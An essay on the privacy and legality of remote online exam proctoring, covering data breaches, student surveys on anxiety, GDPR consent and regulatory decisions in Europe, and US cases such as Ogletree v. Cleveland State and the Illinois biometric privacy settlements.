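In June 2020, hackers took the details of about 444,000 ProctorU accounts, according to the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned (2020). The records included names, home addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords (Tom's Guide, *More than 400,000 hit by data breach at online exam site*, 2020). ProctorU disabled the server after someone offered the files on a web forum that July.

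Hackread's *Online exam tool ProctorU admits breach after hackers leak its database* reports that ProctorU's investigation found no exam videos or other recordings, government identity documents, Social Security numbers or financial information in the leaked records, and that everyone affected had opened an account by March 2015. Memorial University in Canada, which had nine affected students, considered the risk low because the data was old and the passwords were not in plain text (Alcock, 2020, *ProctorU data breach*).

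Most worryingly, the company still had home addresses from accounts at least five years old, and some of those students had probably long since graduated. Hackers could not have stolen the records if the company had deleted them.

The breach confirmed some students' fears. The student council at the University of Sydney had voted in May 2020 to ask the university not to use ProctorU. The council's president, Liam Donohoe, told the student newspaper Honi Soit that the council had "consistently warned the University that this could happen" and demanded that the university suspend the software. In 2021, the US senator Ron Wyden pressed ProctorU into having an independent security audit because he was not convinced it had done enough to stop hackers from reaching students' computers through its extension.

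Other exam data can be just as sensitive as a recording. In October 2026, California announced a months-long breach at Educational Testing Service, which runs the state's school tests. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that the stolen data included information about children's disabilities and testing accommodations. Proctoring companies also hold accommodation requests, although this breach did not involve proctoring recordings.

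### Filming a home

An invigilator in an exam hall sees what students bring with them. A webcam at home may also show a bed, medicines, religious objects, and signs of how much money the household has. For a room scan, students have to film the room, including any of these things in it.

Students can hide some possessions before the exam, but they cannot control everything the system records. Coghlan and colleagues mention a student whose credit card details accidentally appeared on the screen. They also imagine software that flags political propaganda or pornography in the room. No company is known to do this, but a human reviewer could see such irrelevant material in any recording.

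The recording may also include family members and housemates who did not agree to take part in an exam. The camera may film a brother asleep in a shared bedroom, and the microphone may pick up a private phone call in the next room. Proctorio says its face detection may flag how many people are near the student but does not try to identify them. They still appear in the video. A housemate may not know which company or university has the video, and would have trouble asking either to delete it.

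Guidance for instructors tends to treat other people in the home as an exam problem. The Stearns Center notes that students worry about a roommate, relative or pet coming in, and suggests explaining that a flag does not automatically fail anyone. That may reassure the student, but it does not protect the roommate's privacy. Recording only the screen would keep everyone else in the home off camera, but it would also miss notes and helpers in the room.

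### What students think of it

The survey by Balash and colleagues is the most detailed account of students' views. In November and December 2020, they recruited 102 people in the United States who said they had taken a proctored exam, 27 through Reddit and 75 through Prolific. Of the respondents, 52% agreed that proctoring was too invasive, and 61% were concerned about sharing personal information with proctoring companies.

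But more of the students were comfortable with monitoring overall (45%) than uncomfortable (37%), and they were almost evenly divided on whether it was a reasonable trade-off between privacy and exam integrity. Their comfort depended on the method. About half were comfortable with a locked-down browser, but only about a quarter with webcam or screen recording. They were least comfortable with software that monitored their browser history.

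Some students were comfortable with remote proctoring because they trusted their university. One told Balash and colleagues that the university "would not use the proctoring service if their software was dangerous". That trust may have been misplaced in 2020, when universities were buying the software in a hurry. The pandemic also made students more willing to accept remote proctoring, since the alternative might have been a crowded exam hall. Even so, 58 of the 102 students preferred traditional exams and 30 preferred remotely proctored ones.

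The team also analysed 613 reviews of proctoring extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Of these, 83% were negative and 55% raised privacy concerns, though angry students were probably overrepresented.

When asked what it was like to be monitored, 26 of the survey participants described a negative experience and 18 a positive one. One of the 18 said it helped them stay focused. Another student felt they "had to perform in a certain way" because someone might be watching. Only two participants said the software had ever accused them of cheating, so students evidently change how they behave even without being accused or knowing that anyone is watching.

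The stress is severe for some students. One of the disabled students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed had a panic attack during an exam and had to talk themselves through the rest of it. The student also thought it was wrong that a stranger was watching.

### Does the anxiety lower marks?

Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, looked for a link between anxiety and exam scores. They surveyed 237 undergraduates in a large introductory course at an American public university in autumn 2020. The students all took three midterms and a final through Proctorio. They completed a standard test-anxiety questionnaire and answered questions about proctoring, including whether they worried about being wrongly flagged.

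Most students said proctored exams made them more anxious. More anxious students had slightly lower exam scores, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24 (−1 is a perfect negative correlation), but worry about wrongful flags had almost no correlation with scores. When the researchers accounted for students' general test anxiety, the link between anxiety about proctoring and the final exam score was no longer significant.

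Woldeab and Brothen used midterm scores, practice attempts, coursework and other measures to predict the final exam score. None of the anxiety measures improved the prediction. They conclude that neither anxiety nor worry about flags directly harmed performance.

The last analysis could have missed some harm, because the midterms also took place under Proctorio. Suppose monitoring lowers an anxious student's score by five marks on every exam. The midterm scores would already reflect that loss, so anxiety would add little to a prediction of the final score.

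Students who worried about flags did about as well as other monitored students. But the study also had no unmonitored group, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot show how any of these students would have done without a camera.

The students who volunteered for the survey, in return for extra credit, averaged 218 out of 255 points in the course, compared with 194 for those who didn't. The results may therefore miss some of the students who struggled most.

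In the anonymous course evaluation, 22 of the 155 students who responded (14%) mentioned anxiety or worry about the final exam. Woldeab and Brothen also play down this result, reporting it as 6.6% of all 332 students in the class and saying it does not indicate widespread concern. The evaluation asked only how the exam had gone and whether there had been problems, so other students may have been anxious without mentioning it.

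The same study compared the suspicion levels that Proctorio gave white and non-white students and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against a racial gap in that course. But the researchers combined all non-white students into one group, which could hide a gap that affected only Black students.

Other research suggests that monitoring may be worse for students who are already anxious. In an earlier study, Woldeab and Brothen compared 44 students who took a final exam through ProctorU with 587 who took it at a testing centre. The link between test anxiety and lower scores was stronger in the ProctorU group, mainly among the most anxious students. But the students chose where to take the exam, so the groups may have differed in other ways. According to *Watching the watchers*, Karim and colleagues' study of 582 people found that scores were similar but people reported more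 stress in the remote setting.

Woldeab and Brothen suggest giving students several low-stakes proctored exams so that they get used to the system. This may calm some of them, but it also means more hours of recordings. A practice exam whose recording the university deletes immediately would mostly avoid this problem.

### Is it any different from an exam hall?

Defenders of remote proctoring can reply that exam halls already invade students' privacy. Strangers watch students closely for hours and may inspect their belongings, and hardly anyone objects. ProctorU makes a version of this argument when it presents its methods as a substitute for what a classroom proctor can see.

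Coghlan and colleagues take this reply seriously but think the comparison is incomplete. They argue that an invigilator would have to sit beside one student and stare at their face throughout the exam to match remote proctoring. A remote reviewer can also pause the video and watch it again in private. The other people in an exam hall give students some protection from an invigilator who behaves badly, whereas a student at home cannot know whether someone is leering at the video or sharing it.

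They also point out that invigilators can prevent cheating by warning students on the spot. A reviewer who watches a recording later cannot do that, so their main remaining option is to accuse the student.

These differences depend on how the university uses the software. A teacher who watches a small class over a video call without recording it can warn students immediately and leaves no video to replay. Encryption that keeps out company staff addresses part of the objection, but not the concern about filming a bedroom. Some students may find an exam hall more intrusive than their own room. Coghlan and colleagues accept that privacy depends partly on what each person minds others seeing, but conclude that proctoring needs a stronger justification when students do mind.

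The argument about autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices, concerns how much control students lose. A student at home may avoid muttering, looking aside or going to the bathroom for fear of being flagged, even though these are often allowed in an exam hall. The proctoring company may also use the recordings to train its software without properly telling the student. Consent is a separate problem when refusing means missing the exam.

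Coghlan and colleagues do not think that a loss of autonomy rules out proctoring, because universities restrict students' choices in many justifiable ways and preventing cheating protects other students. They also note that critics once compared the plagiarism checker Turnitin to compulsory drug testing, an objection that many people now consider exaggerated. But getting used to a tool does not make it harmless, and proctoring can examine a student's face and bedroom, whereas Turnitin checks an essay the student has chosen to hand in. Coghlan and colleagues argue that universities should keep even justified restrictions as small as possible and explain them.

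Coghlan and colleagues worry that universities could help make surveillance normal elsewhere, though they admit that this risk is very hard to assess. They mention that the maker of Proctortrack also sells software for monitoring people who work from home. The risk to trust within a university is more immediate. Balash and colleagues argue that a university signals distrust when it monitors students in ways they consider unnecessary. They recommend using as few kinds of monitoring as an exam needs and giving students a reason for each one.

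## Can a student freely consent to being monitored?

A student cannot freely consent to monitoring if the alternative is missing a compulsory exam. European data protection authorities have largely rejected consent as a legal ground for proctoring, but universities can rely on other grounds. Courts and regulators have therefore focused on whether the monitoring was necessary and what the software did with images of students' faces, and they have reached opposite conclusions about similar products.

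### What valid consent requires

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable. Filming someone in their bedroom is a serious intrusion, but it may be fine if the person has agreed. The agreement counts only if they knew what they were agreeing to and could have said no.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies the same idea to personal data. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. People must also be able to refuse consent, or withdraw it later, without being disadvantaged.

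A university can meet most of these conditions with a well-written form that explains who will see the recording, how the software analyses it and when the university will delete it. The form can also list each use separately, so that a student can agree to be recorded for the exam but refuse to let the company use the recording to improve its product.

However, no consent form can make a student's agreement free. Suppose a degree requires a statistics course whose only exam is on camera. A student who refuses to be filmed will fail the course and cannot graduate. Clicking "I agree" shows only that she would rather be filmed than lose her degree. She also can't easily withdraw her consent during the exam, because she would have to abandon it.

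Accepting a university's rules at enrolment and agreeing to take its exams does not mean agreeing to every way of supervising them. Many of the students who faced proctoring in 2020 had enrolled before their university bought the software. Invigilators in an exam hall rely on the university's authority to run exams, not on students' consent, and the university can be asked to justify how it uses that authority.

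#### "You could have gone elsewhere"

A recent Italian case about online lectures shows how regulators apply these conditions. eCampus, an online university, ran a course for trainee teachers with 400 to 500 people in each class. At first, trainees confirmed their attendance by clicking a pop-up. From April 2024, they had to take a webcam photograph during the lecture, and software compared it with an earlier one. According to the privacy notice, they could not attend without consenting.

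eCampus argued that this consent was free because trainees could take the course in person at another institution. Italy's data protection authority disagreed and fined the university €50,000, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) explains. The authority cited guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. According to this guidance, an organisation cannot call consent free just because a competitor offers a similar service without the condition. Otherwise, a person's freedom would depend on what other companies happened to offer.

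The authority also thought students were unlikely to consent freely because a university that performs a public task has more power than they do. Both arguments apply at least as strongly to exams. A student two years into a degree cannot easily change universities to avoid webcam monitoring.

Other regulators had already reached similar conclusions about proctoring. Giannopoulou and colleagues compared eight decisions from six European countries. The Portuguese authority found that a university had in effect imposed consent, because students could not take the exam without giving it. The Icelandic authority doubted that consent could be valid at all, given the relationship between a university and its students.

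### What universities can rely on instead

The GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. Most of the decisions that Giannopoulou and colleagues compared accepted that running exams and awarding reliable degrees is such a task, at private universities as well as public ones. The Icelandic authority used a different ground, "legitimate interests", and decided that the university's interest in honest exams outweighed the students' interest in not being monitored.

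Rejecting consent as the legal basis for monitoring stops a university from relying on agreement that students were forced to give, but it also disadvantages students by letting the university decide for all of them. Students can still object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the university has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

Monitoring is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work well enough. It is proportionate if its benefits justify the intrusion. For example, a camera might be the only way to stop students copying in a short weekly quiz, but two hours of bedroom video would be a large intrusion just to protect 1% of the mark.

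In 2020, France's data protection authority thought that live video or occasional snapshots did not look disproportionate at first sight, but that facial recognition or remote control of a student's computer might be. In Sweden, Lund University's *Digital examination* tells staff that the public interest can justify live invigilation that stores no data, but that recording students at home is a "serious infringement of their personal privacy". Staff must decide before each exam whether a recording is necessary and why.

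#### When face data needs more

European law gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data about health, race and religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. To use such data, an organisation needs an exception as well as an ordinary legal ground. The most relevant exceptions here are explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law.

Explicit consent requires a clear statement of agreement, but that agreement must still be free, and students can't easily refuse monitoring when the exam is compulsory. If the university can't rely on consent, it needs a law that covers this use of biometric data, and many countries may not have one.

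Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary video also needs an exception, since it can show a student's skin colour, a headscarf or a box of medicine. An appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that it doesn't need one if the university isn't trying to learn such things. Giannopoulou and colleagues favour a broader reading. They cite a later case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of a person's spouse can reveal that person's sexual orientation, and therefore counts as using sensitive data. On that reading, almost every recorded webcam exam would need an exception, whether or not the software analysed faces.

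### Four universities, four decisions

Decisions about four universities show how much the details matter.

| University | Software | How it checked students | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam | Proctorio | Automated flags, then human review | Courts allowed it in 2020 and 2021 |
| IT University of Copenhagen | ProctorExam | Recordings for people to review | Regulator accepted it in 2021 |
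| Bocconi University, Milan | Respondus | Automated flags and a face template | Regulator fined the university €200,000 in 2021 |
| McMaster University, Ontario | Respondus | Automated flags, then human review | Regulator accepted the collection of data in 2024 but not all its uses |

#### Amsterdam and Copenhagen: was there another way to hold the exam?

The University of Amsterdam chose Proctorio after the Dutch government closed university buildings in March 2020. It limited the software to the pandemic and to exams with no suitable alternative. Two student councils and a student sued to stop its use. Cursor's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* reports that they lost in June 2020. They lost again on appeal a year later.

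*Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) reproduces the appeal judgment and comments on it. Both sides agreed that the university was performing a public task, so the appeal was mainly about whether proctoring was necessary for that task. The university argued that essays, open-book exams and oral exams would not work for courses that mainly test recall, and that unsupervised students could share answers in WhatsApp groups. The court accepted these arguments.

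The students suggested an honour code, strict time limits, shuffled questions, open questions with a plagiarism check, and live supervision over Zoom. The court replied that they had not shown that a workable alternative existed for every type of exam, and had not named an exam for which the university had used Proctorio even though another method was available. The court also rejected their proposals to record only now and then or to blur part of the picture, because this would make it harder to establish afterwards whether someone had cheated.

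Eskens, a law lecturer at VU Amsterdam, thinks the court equated written exams on campus with webcam exams too easily. She also points out that recall should be central to only a few first-year courses, so the university's argument would not justify proctoring in most other courses. But she considers several of the students' other arguments weak, because they relied on what the software might do, without evidence that it did.

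The burden of proof was a serious obstacle for the students, because a university knows which exams it sets and what other formats it has tried, while a student council would have to find this out course by course. Giannopoulou and colleagues attribute the Dutch result more to the students' lack of evidence than to a finding that automated proctoring is generally acceptable.

Some evidence suggested that universities could manage without proctoring. In a 2021 survey of 38 institutions in Britain, Italy and the Netherlands, which received 194 responses, only 13% of educators had used proctoring during the pandemic. The researchers warn that the results cannot be generalised. In January 2021, a data leak led Hanze University of Applied Sciences in Groningen to hold exams without the proctoring it had announced. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked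 whether this meant proctoring had not been strictly necessary. The question is fair, though a university might accept more cheating for a few weeks than it would every year.

Dutch lawyers had disagreed about the case from the start. *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* (2020) argued that proctoring could be a lawful alternative to an exam hall, while Eskens (2020), in *De wettelijke mogelijkheden voor online proctoring door universiteiten zijn zeer beperkt*, thought universities had very little legal room for it. The Dutch government later cited the appeal ruling as confirmation that universities can organise proctoring in line with the GDPR (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The ruling does confirm this, but it concerned a temporary order during a pandemic, and the judges said the debate would be entirely different if online exams were no longer needed.

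The IT University of Copenhagen had a stronger case because it used less monitoring. Denmark's data protection authority concluded that the university's use of ProctorExam in spring 2020 complied with the rules (Rosengaard, 2021, *The Danish Data Protection Agency*). The university used the program for just one exam, in which every question had a single correct answer and students did not have to explain their reasoning, so an outside helper could have supplied the answers without leaving any trace in the student's work.

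The Danish authority also found that the university had chosen the least intrusive program and kept the recordings for only 21 days. Staff checked some students' identity cards by eye instead of using facial recognition. The authority's criticisms were minor. It thought the university should have told students that the program recorded their browsing and could capture sensitive information.

In May 2019, the same authority had been much stricter with Fredericia Gymnasium, a secondary school that used a program called ExamCookie (the date comes from the risk assessment of Rysensteen, another Danish school). The authority found that Fredericia had collected too much data, lacked a valid ground for using sensitive data and had not informed students properly. So the Copenhagen decision does not mean that Danish regulators approve of exam monitoring in general.

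#### Bocconi: when is a face biometric data?

In September 2021, the Italian authority fined Bocconi, a private university, €200,000 after a student complained about Respondus (Enforcement Tracker). According to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), the main reasons were that Bocconi informed students poorly and used biometric data without a legal basis.

The authority decided that the software used biometric data because it made a template of the student's face from the video. No Italian law allowed universities to do this to protect exams, so it was unlawful even if it was useful. The authority also considered the automated flags a form of profiling, meaning that software evaluated each student's behaviour. It held that a specific law would have to deal with the risks, such as a student losing an exam result. The first Amsterdam court, by contrast,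 had accepted a law that set out only the main features of the university's task.

The biometric finding is debatable. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. Software that only estimates which way a head is turned may not be able to tell one student from another. A face template that the software compares with later images fits this definition better, because it is used to check whether the same person is still there.

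Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, backed the regulator in May 2024. Its *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) held that data is biometric if software processes a video or photograph in a way that allows or confirms someone's identification, even if a person checks the result at the end. In Italy, human review therefore does not remove the need for a law on biometric data.

A court in Milan also confirmed the Bocconi decision in November 2025, according to Garante Privacy's eCampus ruling. The fine may have been reduced, since Constructor's company blog post *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* reports that the official amount is now €150,000.

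The Italian authority criticised Bocconi's system because it produced new information about students' behaviour rather than only blocking functions on their computers. It did not object to every form of control. In November 2025, Bocconi University (2025) listed LockDown Browser, which blocks other programs, among its tools for written exams that students take in a classroom on their own devices. An instructor in the room can see who is there, so a face template would add little.

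#### McMaster: what else may the company do with the recordings?

The Canadian case began in January 2021 with a complaint from a student who did not want McMaster to know their name. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, opened her own investigation, which she describes in *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2024).

Ontario's law did not require students' consent for the recordings, but McMaster had to show that each kind of information was necessary for a lawful activity, in this case running exams. Under an earlier court ruling, information that is "merely helpful" does not meet this standard, and an institution that can achieve its purpose in another way must do so.

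Kosseim easily accepted LockDown Browser, which collects little more than a student's name and course. She also accepted Respondus Monitor because it collected only what it needed to work. This seems a weaker test than the court's. Any proctoring program needs video to work, so the more important question is whether the exam needs the program, especially once students can return to exam halls. McMaster told her that it could use proctored exams "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim was troubled by this and replied that the law still applied.

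McMaster allowed proctoring if a course was accredited, was mandatory, or had a class size or type of assessment that called for it. These rules could cover a large share of a university's courses. Yet staff had reviewed recordings in only two investigations since 2020. Both students faced misconduct charges, and McMaster said the recordings were essential evidence. It also believed the software deterred other students from misconduct.

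Commissioner Kosseim was stricter about later use of the recordings. Respondus used random samples to improve its product and treated them as anonymous once it had removed names and course details. Kosseim disagreed because a video of a student still identifies them. Students would expect their university to use the video to supervise the exam, but not to let a company use it for its own commercial purposes. Students had no way to refuse this use, so it broke the law.

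Respondus could evidently offer the service without this use, since it had already said it excluded data from the EU and California. Kosseim recommended that McMaster get a written promise from Respondus to stop this use unless students consented. If the company did not promptly agree and act on it, she recommended suspending Respondus Monitor until McMaster had a better contract.

Students can freely consent to helping improve the software because they can refuse and still take the exam, although consent cannot justify the exam recording itself. The university must ask for this consent separately, and the "no" button should be as easy to find as the "yes" button.

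### Why similar software led to different results

Automated analysis made a university's legal position riskier, but the outcome depended just as much on national law, on what the university had documented and on which side had to prove what. Bocconi and McMaster both used Respondus, and the University of Amsterdam's software also flagged behaviour.

Regulators could demand an impact assessment, in which an organisation sets out the risks of using data and considers less intrusive options. The Italian and Portuguese authorities found that universities had not properly assessed whether their proctoring was necessary and proportionate. eCampus first told the regulator that it needed no assessment, then sent an unsigned, undated spreadsheet after it had stopped using the system. The Amsterdam judges examined the impact assessment less closely and required the students to prove more.

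How long a university keeps data can also affect the decision. Bocconi planned to store it for five years but cut this to one during the investigation, compared with 21 days in Copenhagen. In the eCampus case, the Italian authority said that long storage is hard to justify for identity checks. If the software confirms who someone is, the university no longer needs the photograph once the course or exam is over. If it doesn't, staff can promptly check the person's identity themselves. A university may need exam video for longer, because a marker may notice suspicious answers weeks later, but this doesn't justify keeping every recording for years. Kosseim recommended that Respondus delete McMaster's data at least once a year.

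Poor notices were among the most common failings. Bocconi's left out important details about storage, transfers abroad and how the flags worked. McMaster had published useful information, but students had to piece it together from several web pages. But the Amsterdam appeal court did not require a full explanation of how the software detects suspicious behaviour, because such an explanation might help cheats. A university can inform students without helping cheats by explaining which behaviours the software looks for, who reviews the flags and how to challenge them, while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

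Regulators also disagreed about human review. The Portuguese authority doubted that a teacher could make a real decision without instructions or knowing how the software calculated its scores. McMaster's instructors were supposed to review the flags and talk to the student first, and could see the recording only with permission from the academic integrity office. Kosseim thought this oversight was appropriate but wanted students to have an informal way to get a flag removed before formal proceedings began.

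The Italian and Portuguese authorities faulted universities for sending data to the United States without adequate safeguards. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, noted that students had not shown that Proctorio or American intelligence agencies could read the recordings, which were encrypted and stored in the EU. Giannopoulou and colleagues object that the GDPR requires safeguards in advance, so students should not have to prove that someone could access their data.

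A security flaw reported less than three weeks after the appeal ruling gives this objection some support. On June 18, 2021, the security firm Computest told Proctorio about the flaw, which could have let criminals switch on students' webcams and reach their email accounts, according to Ad Valvas. Proctorio fixed it within a week. The flaw did not expose the encrypted recordings that the court had considered, but students can hardly be expected to find such risks themselves.

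The European data protection cases hardly dealt with discrimination. Eskens thought the strongest arguments against proctoring might come from outside privacy law, though they would be harder to prove in court, as Robin Pocornie later found. The EU's AI Act now adds separate duties that apply whether or not a student consented.

### What a meaningful choice would look like

Kosseim wanted McMaster to let every student choose an in-person exam instead of online proctoring. Discomfort with the software would be a sufficient reason, so a student would not need a disability or a religious reason. McMaster had already offered some choice to students registered for accommodations. It arranged for 34 of them in 2020–21 and 32 the following year to be supervised by a person over Zoom, which removed the automated analysis but still required a camera in the home.

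The Open Universiteit (2020), a Dutch distance-learning university, told students that its proctored home exams were optional. It also urged those who took them to cover the national identity number on their identity card before showing the card. Making the exams optional is a good start, but its value depends on what other exams students can take instead.

An Icelandic university let students without suitable facilities at home take the online exam in its own buildings, and the data protection authority counted this in the university's favour. But one student could not accept the offer because his wife may have been exposed to COVID-19. Giannopoulou and colleagues doubt that he had any real way to avoid the proctoring.

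This supports the wider objection that an inconvenient alternative is no choice, although not every inconvenience makes consent invalid. It is reasonable to ask a student who dislikes being filmed and lives 20 minutes from campus to take a bus. The situation is very different for a student who would lose a day's wages, have to wait until next term and graduate late, or have to travel 280 miles, as one ACCA candidate would have done.

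A reasonable test is whether a student who objects to monitoring could take the other exam without losing marks, significant money or progress towards the degree. To meet it, a university would have to:

- offer an equivalent exam at about the same time, for the same credit
- tell students about it before they commit to the course
- let them choose it without giving a reason
- pay for travel or use a nearby test centre if the distance is large.

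Students must also be able to choose the alternative without attracting suspicion. If only three people in a class of 200 refuse the camera, their instructor may wonder what they have to hide. The university can reduce this risk by treating the exam hall as an ordinary option and not telling markers which students used it. It should also ask students why they chose as they did. If few choose the hall, the reason could be that most are happy with proctoring or that the hall is too far away.

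All this costs money, and a distance-learning university may have no halls of its own. It could instead offer live supervision without recording or a different kind of assessment. If it can offer none of these, it should not describe the monitoring as voluntary. It would have to rely on another legal ground, such as its public task, and argue that the monitoring is necessary.

Students could also have a say as a group. The Amsterdam student councils argued that the university needed their approval for proctoring, but the appeal court disagreed, partly because the exam rules already allowed supervision. Radboud University's governing board took the opposite view of its own representative assembly, according to a question put to the Dutch education minister. A council's approval cannot replace individual consent, since most students may be content with proctoring that is much worse for those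 who share a bedroom. But a council can influence the choice of product before the university signs a contract, when picking a less intrusive one is still easy.

Even a student with a real choice can consent only for themselves. The Icelandic student also worried that the software might record his wife, who was having a remote medical consultation during his exam. The authority thought this unlikely in the circumstances and dismissed that part of the complaint on procedural grounds.

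## What have American courts and lawmakers decided?

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR, so students who object to remote proctoring have had to rely on narrower laws. In 2022, a federal judge ruled that a public university in Ohio had violated a student's constitutional rights by making him film his bedroom, but the order protects only that student. In Illinois, two software companies paid to settle claims under the state's biometric data law, but courts held that several universities were exempt because they counted as financial institutions. California has a law specifically about proctoring companies, but it does not give students a right to refuse proctoring.

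### The scan of Aaron Ogletree's bedroom

Aaron Ogletree was a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in spring 2021, when most of its classes were remote because of the pandemic. He said health problems kept him from attending in person. In January, he objected to a line in a course syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it three days later.

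According to Judge J. Philip Calabrese's opinion in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2022), the testing office emailed Ogletree on February 17, about two hours before a test, that a proctor would check his identity card, surroundings and materials. Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around his work area and he did not have time to secure them. He lived with his mother and two siblings, and testified that his bedroom was the only place he could take the test alone, as the university required.

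The proctor asked for a room scan, and Ogletree complied. The scan took less than a minute, perhaps only ten seconds. The proctor said she saw no tax documents, but students taking the test could see each other's scans, and an outside company kept the recording.

Cleveland State had no written policy requiring room scans, but the recorded instructions for both of its proctoring products, Respondus and Honorlock, included a request for one. The proctor assumed that scans were required unless the professor said otherwise. If a student had refused, she would have let them take the test and then told the professor, but no student ever had.

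#### Why the judge called it a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities. A search occurs when the government intrudes on privacy that a person expects and society accepts as reasonable to expect. Calabrese found that a student's bedroom easily met this test.

The university argued that room scans were too routine to count as searches. It cited a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court let police look at marijuana plants from an aircraft because flights overhead were common. Calabrese replied that a room scan shows the inside of a home, which nobody can normally see without a warrant or an invitation. He added that the common use of cameras does not allow the government to point one into a house.

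The university's better argument relied on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case about a caseworker's visits to the home of a woman on welfare. The Supreme Court held that these visits were not searches, because she could refuse them and lose only her benefits. Cleveland State argued that its scan was less intrusive than those visits, since nobody entered the house and Ogletree chose where to point the camera.

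Calabrese gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. The first was that everyone who qualifies for welfare is entitled to it, whereas a college place is a privilege. It is hard to see why that should give a student more privacy than a welfare recipient. The second, stronger reason was that the welfare rule applied to all recipients and had a known penalty, while Cleveland State's scans depended on the proctor and the professor, and students could not know what would happen if they refused. A university with a clear rule that it applied to everyone might therefore have a better defence.

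#### Why the search was unreasonable

The government can sometimes search people without a warrant or any suspicion, as when schools test athletes for drugs. Courts weigh four factors in such cases, and three of them favoured Ogletree.

| Factor | What the judge found | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy interest | The scan showed an adult's bedroom | Ogletree |
| Character of the intrusion | The scan was brief, but he had short notice and few alternatives, and the university applied its practice unevenly | Ogletree |
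| Purpose | Preventing cheating is a legitimate aim | The university |
| Effectiveness | The university had little evidence that scans worked | Ogletree |

The last factor shows how much a lack of evidence on cheating can matter in court. Ogletree pointed out that students could leave the camera's view during the test and read notes in another room. Scans were also optional for professors, which suggested that they were not essential. The university argued that scans deterred cheating but offered little evidence. It had to show that scans were useful enough to justify looking into a home, though it did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

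#### What the ruling changed

Ogletree's lawyer, Matthew Besser, thought the initial ruling, on August 22, 2022, was the first of its kind in the country, according to ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment*. Cleveland State then changed its policy on room scans. Calabrese declined to say whether the new policy was constitutional, because neither side had given him evidence about how it worked.

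Ogletree asked for an order protecting every student at the university. In December, Calabrese refused, partly because nobody else had complained and other students might have consented. He instead barred the university from making Ogletree do a room scan unless it offers a reasonable alternative or Ogletree expressly consents. Ogletree received no damages, since the Constitution generally protects states from paying them in federal court.

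The ruling therefore did not ban room scans, even at Cleveland State. Both sides appealed. PacerMonitor lists the appeal as closed on December 4, 2023, but does not give the outcome. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a room scan is a search. Judges elsewhere may find Calabrese's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

The ruling does not apply to private universities because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so their students would have no claim under it even for an identical room scan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* lists Cleveland State's public status among the reasons for the decision.

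### The Illinois law on biometric data

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has the opposite gap. It covers private companies and universities but not state agencies, which include most public universities.

*Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) explains the Act's main duties. Before an organisation collects biometric data such as a scan of someone's face, it must tell the person and get their written consent (a "written release"). It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys it, and it may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

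A company can meet the consent rule with a clear form that the student signs before the exam. The law does not require the university to offer an alternative exam, so it does more to inform students than to give them a free choice. Many proctoring companies had no consent form in 2020, and students began to sue.

#### Suits against the software companies

Students sued Respondus over Respondus Monitor, alleging that its terms mentioned audio and video recordings but not biometric data until the company changed them in January 2021 (Biometric Update, *Online proctor faces third biometric privacy suit as BIPA arbitration rules considered*). In March 2022, a federal judge let some of the claims against Respondus and Lewis University, a private university near Chicago, go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Online College Exam Takers See Facial Scanning Lawsuit Trimmed*, 2022).

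In 2023, Respondus agreed to a $6.25 million settlement covering people who had taken an exam with Respondus Monitor in Illinois since November 2015, except students at the state's public institutions. Top Class Actions' *Veiga, et al. v. Respondus Inc* (2023) estimated that each claimant would get about $50, far less than the $1,000 specified in the law.

In *BIPA Settlement*, a message to customers, Respondus denied breaking the law or storing biometric data on its servers. It said it had spent over $1 million on legal costs before any court examined the merits, and that students had sued nearly a dozen of its university customers. The settlement also released those universities from legal claims. Wood (2023) reports in *Student Drops Testing BIPA Suit After State Court Deal* that a Lewis University student then dropped her case permanently.

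ExamSoft also settled with students who had used its software between January 2020 and May 2021. The settlement was worth over $2.25 million, according to *ExamSoft Class Action Settlement* (2022), a page by the students' lawyers, Bursor & Fisher. Students received their shares automatically, and the amount depended on whether they had taken an exam at a public school, at a private school or for the Illinois bar.

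Two other companies paid nothing to the students who sued them. ProctorU's terms of service stated that Alabama law applied, and a federal court in Alabama held that Illinois students who had accepted those terms could not sue under the Illinois law (Inside Class Actions, *Alabama Federal Court Finds Choice of Law Provision Bars BIPA Privacy Lawsuit*, 2022). This result was harsh because students who need to take an exam cannot negotiate the terms of service.

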